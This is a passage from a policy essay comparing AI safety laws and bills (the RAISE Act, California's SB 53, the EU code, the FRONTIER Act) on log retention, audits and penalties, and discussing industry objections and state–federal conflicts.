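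The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft, and it is uncertain whether any of the bills will pass. Separate Senate talks had considered a legal duty to design models to prevent catastrophes, and a government power to block releases, which companies could challenge in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

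Companies are trying to shape the legislation. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticizes a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to legislators for being much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

| Rule | Who must keep records | What they keep, and for how long | Who else may see it | Maximum penalty |
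|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as signed | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Details of safety tests and results, for the model's time in use plus five years | No express right for anyone; officials could demand only the safety protocol | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | Frontier developers that redact published documents | The redacted text, for five years | No express right for anyone | $1 million, then $3 million, but not for failing to keep the text |
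| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers that redact published documents | The redacted text, for five years | No express right for anyone | $1 million per violation |
| EU code and AI Act | Companies that sign the code | A detailed description of evaluations, for ten years | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Very large developers and their assessors | Assessment reports and supporting materials, for five years | Commerce Department and US attorney general | $1 million a day for most duties, but not this one |

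### Scores that sell a product

The record-keeping rules in the table are about severe risks, so most of them would not apply if a company exaggerated its score on an ordinary coding test to win customers.

US advertising law may come closer. A company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before making it, and the Federal Trade Commission can ask to see the evidence. "Our model solves 62% of these tasks" looks like an objective claim, and the obvious evidence for it is the log. The commission could announce that it expects companies to keep the logs behind any score they advertise. This wouldn't give researchers access, but a company that had deleted its logs would have trouble defending the score. Companies could respond by moving their scores from advertisements into technical papers, and the commission would then have to decide whether a system card published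 on launch day is marketing.

### The companies' objections

Cost is a weak objection to keeping logs but a stronger one to audits. A study as deep as METR's at Anthropic also takes up the company's staff time. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor, but a small developer might struggle with these demands, which is a good reason for thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act.

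Secrecy has drawn more complaints. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice says that a bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets and private records at risk. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had a fairly full answer. Auditors could be required to work on company premises, companies could redact the public reports, and the assessment material they gave the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. But an auditor who can't copy anything leaves little for a second auditor to check, and the public would see only the redacted versions of the reports.

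Security is the best reason for companies not to hand over their weights, but none of the rules in the table requires them to. A law could require companies to keep the weights themselves and give the regulator only a hash of them.

Companies also complain about conflicting rules. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a June 2026 proposal by OpenAI to write recent and pending state laws into a single federal framework, which the company called "reverse federalism". The complaint is partly justified for reporting, because California gives companies 15 days to report most serious incidents, New York gives them 72 hours, and each state requires its own paperwork. It is much weaker for retention, because a company that keeps a log for ten years also satisfies a five-year rule. The harder conflict is with privacy laws and court orders that require a company to delete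 data, and a retention law would need to specify which takes priority.

Making the rules uniform can also weaken them. New York repealed its replication clause when it aligned its law with California's. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws, so if one of them passed in that form, a state could still enact the clause New York repealed.
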